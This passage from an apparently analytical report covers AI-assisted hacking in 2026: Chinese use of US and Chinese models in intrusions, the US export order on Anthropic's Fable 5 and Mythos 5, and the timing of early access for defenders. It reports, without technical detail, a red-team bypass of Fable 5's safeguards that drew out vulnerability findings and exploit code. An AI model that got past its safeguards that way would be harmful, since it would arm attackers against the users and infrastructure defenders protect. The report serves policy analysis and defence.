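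360 therefore plausibly found a great many flaws, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Authorities had confirmed only about 3% of them, perhaps because the checks take time or because most were minor or already known. CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) calls all 105 confirmed flaws high-risk, while IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos，360联手信创巨头发起“磐石之盾”安全协作计划* (2026) reports that several received that rating. The total more than tripled in about two months, but 360 may have found flaws faster or counted them more loosely. By comparison, Glasswing's members had used Mythos Preview to find more than 6,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

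Zhou said Microsoft had acknowledged three flaws, which had gone unnoticed in Windows, Office and Excel for five, eight and ten years. This is his easiest claim to check. Microsoft's acknowledgement would confirm the flaws, but not how much of the work the AI did.

Nothing supports the claim that 360's system equals Mythos at writing exploits, the area where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of earlier models. No independent tests or benchmarks of 360's system exist, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. Zhou also had a commercial reason to make the comparison.

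360's system may benefit the state even if it is much less capable than Mythos. Cary expects it to help the company find more flaws and pass them to the government faster. Benincasa thinks that once models are similarly capable, the advantage will go to whichever side is fastest to use them in real operations. China already has the reporting channels and contractors for that.

### AI in operations attributed to China

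In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. The campaign was 80 to 90% autonomous, according to seldon.report's *29 October 2026* (2026). The most capable Chinese model that month, Kimi K2 Thinking, did worse on CAISI's hacking tests than the months-old Claude Opus 4, so by using Claude the hackers did not have to wait for a Chinese company to catch up.

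By June 2026 Chinese attackers were combining US and Chinese models. The security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, exploit scripts and the attackers' own logs. The attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to adapt exploits, evade defences and write phishing pages. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) lists government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan among the targets, along with financial companies on three continents. The government targets suggest espionage, but stealing logins through a payment platform would suit criminals equally well, so any link to the state is uncertain.

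Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, documented another attacker who mixed models. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek, to choose targets, assess vulnerabilities and write code, but also had access to Claude Opus through a proxy and had a tool configured for GLM, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. An attacker with several models can give routine work to a cheap one and difficult problems to a stronger one, and loses little if one company closes an account.

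In September, Google reported that Chinese hackers were placing AI on networks they had already breached, which helped them stay hidden, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). Google also said some groups were automating large parts of an intrusion. A small open-weight model would suit use on a breached network because it can run on the victim's machines without contacting an outside service.

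The most serious case became public on 4 December, when the *New York Times* reported breaches at several US agencies. US officials were quite confident that hackers affiliated with China had broken into an unclassified intelligence-analysis system used by the CIA, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The FBI's national crime database and networks at the Agriculture Department were also compromised. Reuters could not verify the report, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

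The hackers probably used Artex, an open-source tool that automates an attack from the first survey of a network to the theft of data. *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) states that a Chinese engineer released it in the summer for organisations to test their own security. Artex is agent software, not a model, so its use alone does not show whether the attack ran on a US or a Chinese model. If the account is right, attackers used a free defensive tool against US agencies within about six months of its release.

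State hackers probably rely on US models less than the known cases suggest. Anthropic and Google can monitor their own services and publish what they find, but no provider can monitor a group that runs DeepSeek on private servers. Hunt.io learned about its case only because it found the attackers' servers. As Chinese models improve, state groups have good reason to switch to them for secrecy, even if US models are still stronger.

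A state could also steal a restricted model. The *Financial Times* reported in December that leading US laboratories were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Anthropic replied that RAND had not had access to its systems.

### China as a defender

Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, so the flaws that Mythos Preview found put them at risk too. Yet no Chinese company could join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC, whose comments are translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, complained that Chinese companies would have to find and repair the flaws alone, which would cost more and leave them exposed for longer.

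Exclusion from Glasswing harms Chinese defenders less when the software is open source, because repairs become public and anyone can install them. But they still lose the advance warning, and a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. The exclusion matters more for software made and used mainly in China. Glasswing's members have little reason to check that software, while a US intelligence agency with a similar model would have strong reason to. Zhou called this danger "one-way transparency".

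China's rules make it hard to give a Chinese company access, because the company might have to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours about any flaw it found in the software it uses. Microsoft has faced this problem with its early-warning programme for security firms. According to Natto Thoughts, Chinese members face a conflict between the programme's confidentiality terms and domestic policies that encourage or require them to report vulnerabilities.

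The Chinese government treats US models as a threat. In September Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The US and China have long accused each other of attacking critical infrastructure, and 360 says it has spent 20 years dealing with foreign hackers hidden in Chinese networks. Chen's concern may be sincere, since he runs an agency that hacks other countries and knows better than most what an intelligence service could do with such a model.

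At the June conference, Zhou launched the "Shield of Bedrock" plan, a smaller Chinese counterpart to Glasswing that gives domestic technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure first access to 360's tools. IT168 lists the operating-system makers UnionTech and Kylin, the chip designers Hygon, Phytium and Biren, and China Mobile's cloud business among the first members. These companies make the products that Glasswing is least likely to protect. The plan's usefulness depends on how good 360's tools are.

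Everyone else in China faces what three analysts at the research company Gartner call double exclusion. In *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险*, written for technology managers in China, Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) explain that these managers' companies could use neither Mythos nor 360's tool. The analysts recommended making repairs faster and isolating local systems from the rest of a company's network. Since November, both these companies and their attackers have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

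### What a better model adds for states and for criminals

A state hacking group already has skilled people, so for routine operations a model mainly increases how many they can run. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of the work in each operation, the same staff can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many. Taken literally, the 80 to 90% autonomy of the Claude Code campaign implies five to ten times as many operations. The real gain is probably smaller, because people still have to choose targets and make sense of stolen documents. If breaking in were 60% of the total work and AI did 85% of that part, the same staff could run about twice as many operations.

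A model may let a criminal group without a skilled hacker carry out attacks that were previously impossible for it. A Chinese security researcher quoted by ChinaTalk saw lower barriers to entry as the main consequence of Mythos, since a serious attack used to need at least one skilled person. In July, Kimi K3 still usually needed help from such a person for difficult attacks. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a reasonably protected simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

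That success rate is also more useful to criminals than to intelligence agencies. A ransomware gang can try hundreds of companies and extort the ones it breaks into. An intelligence agency often wants access to one particular network, which a security team may be watching, and a failed attempt that is detected could expose the whole operation. States would benefit more from advances in writing exploits for well-protected software and in avoiding detection.

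OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that using AI to find software flaws favours government attackers over defenders, because organisations already can't fix all the flaws they know about and an attacker needs only one. This is a good reason to doubt that finding more flaws will by itself make anyone safer. But the same reasoning applies to criminals, whose usual victims fix software more slowly than the best-guarded targets of intelligence agencies.

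Criminals can also go beyond open models and old flaws. In May, Google confirmed that a criminal had used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor authentication and build a working exploit before any defender knew of the flaw, according to Creative Collaboration's *AI finds 10,000 vulnerabilities. China is copying the models* (2026). In the Hunt.io case, by contrast, suspected spies broke into a Thai government system through SQL injection, a well-known attack that skilled hackers could have carried out without AI.

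If models mainly help skilled teams do more, companies that investigate breaches should see known groups running more campaigns at once. They should see more competent attacks by people with no earlier record if models mainly help beginners.

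## Export controls on model access, and developers in other countries

In June 2026 the US government used export law to control who could use an AI model, as well as who could buy the chips that run it. It told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone. Officials wanted to keep a hacking tool away from Chinese and Russian intelligence services. But the order also affected allied countries, where only ten days earlier Anthropic had begun inviting organisations to use its models for defence.

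### How using a model can count as an export

US export rules cover more than shipping goods abroad. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* lists the kinds of transfer the order covered. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it on within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the rules treat like a shipment to that person's home country. A Californian company can therefore need a licence to let an Indian engineer in its office read a controlled design file.

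These definitions fit a model's weights fairly well, because weights are files that someone can send abroad. A January 2025 rule put export controls on the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

It is less clear whether export controls cover the use of a model. A customer in Singapore who sends Claude a question gets text back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on this ever since. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over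 remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

The Commerce Department based the June order on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows BIS to tell a particular company, in a private notice known as an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

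Neither provision fits the order easily. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name that item. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The government could reply that when a model writes an exploit for someone abroad, something dangerous does cross the border. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been aiming only at such offensive output. If so, the order was much too broad, because most requests to Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking.

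No court has decided the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Legion used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The November rule on renting chips abroad avoids this problem by requiring a licence for chips that go to a data centre, so BIS does not have to treat a customer's login as an export.

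### The order and its withdrawal

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up a voluntary process for testing new models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national to use either model, and Anthropic disables both |
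| 26 June | The department exempts listed US organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) states that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

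The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick's letter identified the danger as use by foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the evidence. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

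The exemption of 26 June was narrow. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The exemption covered more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

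Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on how it releases these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) both report that Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change. By the time the department dropped the requirement, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests.

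The government continued to influence access after the order ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on 30 June the company was still coordinating with officials before giving Mythos 5 to more partners, including those abroad. OpenAI had received no such order, but at the government's request it also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at first. A developer that expects an "is informed" letter may restrict foreign access without receiving one.

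### What the order could delay

A ban on foreign users can make it harder for attackers to use a model directly and for rival developers to copy it, but the June order probably did little to hinder either group.

The ability that alarmed the government was already available in other models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the test. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7 in Beijing, so a US order could not keep this ability from China.

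The order also did not restrict other strong US models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept access to Mythos Preview. That model was only modestly weaker than Mythos 5, so it was nearly as useful to an attacker. During the same weeks, OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

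Copiers lost access to Fable 5 for at most 18 days, or 8 to 15% of a lag of four to seven months. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because Moonshot and Z.ai were copying mainly from other US models. Even if the newest models were permanently banned, copiers could still use models from a few months earlier. To slow them much more, the government would have to bar foreigners from every strong US model, and US companies would lose most of their foreign customers.

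Checking nationality is also a weak defence against people who already lie about who they are. The proxy services that resell Claude in China could pose as Americans. Strict identity checks would make this more expensive, but a company can run those checks on all its customers without refusing foreign ones, such as a hospital in Lyon.

An access ban does not stop a foreign developer from training its own model. If the order had stayed in force, defenders abroad without access to Mythos 5 would have waited 146 days, until 5 November, for Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Attackers could download those weights the same day, so a lasting ban would have taken away foreign defenders' entire head start over attackers with a model of that strength. Even the 18-day order took away about an eighth of the time between Mythos 5's release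 and the publication of those weights.

Foreign staff at US companies, on whom many security teams depend, also lost access. Until the exemption of 26 June, a US power company could not solve a licence problem by keeping the model inside the country, because an engineer on a work visa still counted as a foreign user. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been working on the safeguards the government wanted improved.

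### The government's case and the critics'

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's assessment of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

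There is a reasonable argument for acting fast. When officials learn of a way around the safeguards on a model this widely used, they can't know within hours how many of the blocked capabilities it unlocks. If it unlocks all of them, a hostile intelligence service might collect exploits in a few days that stay useful for months, while customers can recover from losing a service for two weeks. The order also gave the government leverage. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for the government's own research. Kessler said other companies now know that BIS can restrict who gets their models if they don't join the voluntary process.

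Critics objected as much to the process as to the order itself. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a law with a fair and transparent process. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. Kessler confirmed that BIS had issued the order without an interagency review, which he said the rules did not require for this kind of letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

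More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic argued that every model on the market has narrow weaknesses of this kind, so applying the same standard to all companies would stop nearly every new release.

The critics were right in this case, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The argument for speed would be much stronger if someone found a way to unlock Mythos 5's full ability to write exploits through Fable 5. Officials need a way to tell these situations apart, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique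 would score close to zero on added ability.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also objects that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. This seriously harms Washington too, because some of the best public evidence about Chinese models comes from Britain's AISI. For example, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which it could not have done without access to the US model.

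A government can also restrict what people do with a model, whatever their nationality. Martin reported that Anthropic said on 8 December that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. This followed reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Such a rule treats Americans and allies alike and doesn't require checking anyone's nationality, but it also stops honest researchers who test encryption to strengthen it.

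### Which allies had access

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its early-access programme would grow from about 50 organisations to about 200, with the new members based in over 15 countries. Each new member had to meet security requirements first, so some may not have received Mythos Preview before the order came ten days later. The Free Press Journal lists seven of the countries and repeats the names the *Financial Times* obtained.

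| Country or body | What is known about access to Mythos models |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI tested Mythos Preview and, later, Mythos 5 |
| European Union | Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the new partners but lost access after 12 June |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Telecom and SK Hynix were among the new partners |
| Belgium | The financial networks Swift and Euroclear, both based there, were among the new partners |
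| France, Germany, Japan, India, Canada, Australia | Each had new partners, but Anthropic did not name them |
| NATO | Among the new partners |

The reported names include no commercial bank. Swift carries payment messages and Euroclear settles trades for banks around the world, but repairing their software does not repair the systems a bank runs itself. The same is true of hospitals and power companies. Some of the new partners work in health care, power and water, but Anthropic did not say which of these are outside the United States.

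Britain is unusual because it gets access through a government laboratory. AISI also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. This arrangement gives British officials early warning of what a model can do, but it does not let a British bank use the model to search its own code. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic also planned to give access to the Five Eyes alliance. The report does not have enough detail to show which agencies, if any, received the model.

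Chatham House says that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The European Commission responded that any measures should not discriminate against international partners, according to VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*. European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that no foreign government can switch off. The State of AI adds that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too much on American technology.

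At the summit, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. This would give allies more certainty than a private letter that one official can change, though Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside the scheme. Countries outside it also have a reason to distrust US promises, because Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A country without access may therefore be attacked with Mythos before it can use the model for defence.

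Most of the world had no access to Mythos Preview from the start. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, which is at most about one in a thousand of that number. As with software used only in China, the organisations with access have little reason to check software used only in one other country.

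On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. About five months later, Moonshot published a model that could attack networks as well as Mythos 5. An organisation that spent the summer waiting for permission to use a US model therefore lost part of those five months.

### Developers outside the United States and China

There is far less evidence about the hacking ability of models from countries other than the US and China. AISI's July study compared two Chinese open models with US ones, and CAISI's lag estimates are for Chinese developers. Neither gives a figure for Mistral in France, Naver and LG in South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, or any Indian or Japanese company.

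If CAISI was right that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, open models from France, South Korea or the Gulf were no better at hacking. GLM-5.2 trailed the US frontier by four to seven months, so those models were probably at least that far behind. This rough inference doesn't cover closed models or models released since June.

In late June the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI launched Fugu, a system that passes work among several companies' models. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sakana presented Fugu as matching Fable 5 on benchmarks without having trained a frontier model. Matching Fable 5 in general ability would not show that Fugu can find or exploit vulnerabilities as well as Mythos 5, especially since Fable 5 sends requests about hacking to a weaker model.

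Fugu's design gives partial protection against another order like the one in June. If one supplier becomes unavailable, the system can send the work to the others. But an order covering all the best US models would leave it with only the remaining models, so its strength still depends on developers in other countries.

Mistral's screening model, Shieldstral, is also a security product. It could help a European hosting company add safeguards to a powerful Chinese model, but it does not measure how well Mistral's own models attack or defend a network.

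South Korea has both domestic developers and early access to a US model. Naver and LG build their own models, while Samsung and two SK group companies joined Glasswing. Samsung and SK's interest in Mythos Preview suggests that domestic models did not yet offer an equivalent, though a careful company would probably use both even if they did.

India relies heavily on US models for ordinary business. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest technology companies, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments. This is general access to Claude, without the extra hacking ability of Mythos. The United Arab Emirates has its own developer and US-backed data centres. The data centres can supply computing power to train or run a model, but hosting American chips does not by itself give the country a frontier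 model.

### Where these countries get the capability

In late 2026 allied countries probably got most of their AI hacking and defence capability from US models. A company in Munich or Osaka could buy GPT-5.5 in the spring, and from July it could buy Fable 5, with filters on the riskiest requests. A few organisations also had Mythos. Chinese open models were some months behind the US models but were available to everyone, and domestic developers mainly added tools and services. No available survey shows what defenders in these countries use, so this ranking is unconfirmed, and it could change quickly.

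Developing a competitive model from scratch would be very hard for most of these countries. In the simple cost model used earlier for China, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing budget matches the leader's capabilities two to four years later. A French or Indian company can shorten that delay considerably by adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro's published weights. It would then trail the US frontier by the usual lag for open models plus the time its own work took. National programmes that take this route can control where a model runs and who sees the data, but they would still depend on a Chinese developer for the model's underlying ability.

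For a defender outside the United States, the choice between a US model and an open one depends on the job. An organisation that scans its software all year would lose about 5% of the year to an 18-day interruption like June's, and a US model several months ahead would often be worth that loss. A team responding to a break-in can't wait 18 days, so it has good reason to keep an open model ready on its own servers. That model doesn't have to be the best available, and the team can limit the danger of a hidden weakness by disconnecting those servers from the internet.

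The June order made this kind of reserve more attractive because it showed those who rely only on US models that the Commerce Department can cut off their access on a Friday evening. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of Kimi. One open-source security researcher told Axios that restricting US models could also leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new attacks. If Washington uses the same power again, it may keep a US model from some attackers for a few weeks and lead many more allied organisations to adopt Chinese models.

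## Timing defensive access

Government orders affected access to US models for a few weeks in 2026. For most of the year, developers chose which defenders got early access to a model. Early access protects defenders only if they have enough time to find and report flaws, then write and install fixes, before attackers get a similar model.

### How the programmes work

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also admitted more than 40 other organisations. It expected members to use Claude Mythos Preview to search code for flaws, test compiled programs, secure individual computers and run penetration tests (authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses). Once the free credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

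In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure favours companies whose software many others depend on and would exclude a regional hospital, however badly an attack might hurt its patients.

Smaller organisations got indirect access first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, such as asking it to write an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

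Anthropic widened direct access on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals. All three include Mythos 5.1 and have fewer safeguards than Anthropic's public models, which still block most security work. Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Just Security says has the same purpose as Glasswing. OpenAI also offers defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and pays for some of the search for flaws through its Daybreak initiative.

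### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Anthropic says Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the whole programme had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds by October. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) gives the total as more than 100,000.

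Most of those flaws are in private code, so outsiders can't count the repairs. The public record covers the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Coopersmith (2026) copied the figures for May to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the figures on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
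| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Patches installed by users | unknown | unknown |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched a little over three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms, maintainers will decide not to fix some of the bugs, and Anthropic may miss patches released without a public notice.

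Critics have read the same data more harshly. The security researcher Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among nearly 38,000 findings, or 0.6%. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

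Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck also divided by all the candidates, most of which Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. The 12% figure is therefore the fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, though it is still low.

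VulnCheck also wrongly took the roughly 1,650 entries marked as duplicates to be flaws that other people had found first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

The critics have a better case about quality. Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes bugs that a project already knows about or will never fix. Maintainers are stricter. According to VulnCheck, the curl project had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, and rated the other six as low severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that highly.

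Organisations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used the older Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the open-source rate, although an unknown number of companies shared the work.

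### The preparation-time calculation

A defender's usable preparation time is the lag L minus the delay d before that defender gets access. To be safe from attackers who use the open model, the defender needs

L − d > t(find) + t(report) + t(fix) + t(install),

where the time to report includes checking that the flaw is real.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November. L is therefore 212 days, or about seven months. The Kimi release is a reasonable end point for attacks on whole networks, since AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. AISI did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro writes exploits, so the preparation time for that skill may have been longer.

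| Defender | Earliest access to a Mythos model | Days before 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's first partners | 7 April | 212 |
| Members invited in June | 2 June | 156 |
| Business customers, through Claude Security | 21 August | 76 |
| Newly vetted security teams | 6 October | 30 |
| Everyone else | none | 0 |

Some of the first partners had several more weeks because they began using the model before the announcement. Defenders without Mythos could use GPT-5.5, which was generally available in the spring, and older models could already find many flaws.

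The time needed varies even more than the time available. Anthropic reported in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. The best available figures on installing patches come from a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial systems by the security company TXOne Networks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report by the think tank IAPS, cites the survey as finding that only 15% installed patches at least monthly, and that operators in most sectors did so quarterly or less often. The next table uses those figures and assumes plausible times for finding and reporting bugs.

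| Days needed | A company's own online service | Open-source software in a plant that updates quarterly | The same plant, with a slow repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Check and report | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Fix | 14 | 14 | 90 |
| Install | 2 | 91 | 91 |
| **Total** | **30** | **142** | **218** |

The online service could have been ready in time even if its owner had not received access until August. A security team given access on 6 October would have finished on the day Moonshot published the weights.

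Whether the plant gets the patch in time depends on when someone begins searching the software it uses. If one of the first partners started in April, the patch would arrive 70 days early. It would arrive 14 days early if a member that joined in June did the search, and 66 days late if a customer started in August. The last column assumes maintainers take 90 days, the usual limit before a finder publishes a flaw. In that case, even if the first partners started in April, the patch would be six days late.

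These totals are optimistic because the two-week average covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. When Anthropic published the average, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. The other 455 might have taken much longer to fix.

### Which step is the bottleneck

Waiting to install updates now causes more delay than finding flaws. In the plant example, a model that found every flaw instantly would save one week out of 142 days, while updating monthly instead of quarterly would save 61 days.

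For open-source software, checking and repair delay the rest of the process. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months. At 1,000 a month, reviewing the 31,590 candidates that remained in November would take more than two and a half years.

Anthropic has tried to speed this up by letting projects skip the review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a free service that sends maintainers the model's reports as soon as a scan is complete. The maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, now have to check those reports themselves. Several had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added more than 4,600 entries to its public ledger, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The ledger undercounts repairs, but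 the difference is large enough to suggest that faster reporting has mostly moved the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers. The service is meant for projects that already keep up with serious reports, which limits the harm but excludes those with the worst backlogs.

More money for maintainers would therefore probably improve safety more than a better model for finding flaws would. In April Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Its August fund added $35 million in model credits for open-source security. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for a maintainer to check whether the patch breaks something else.

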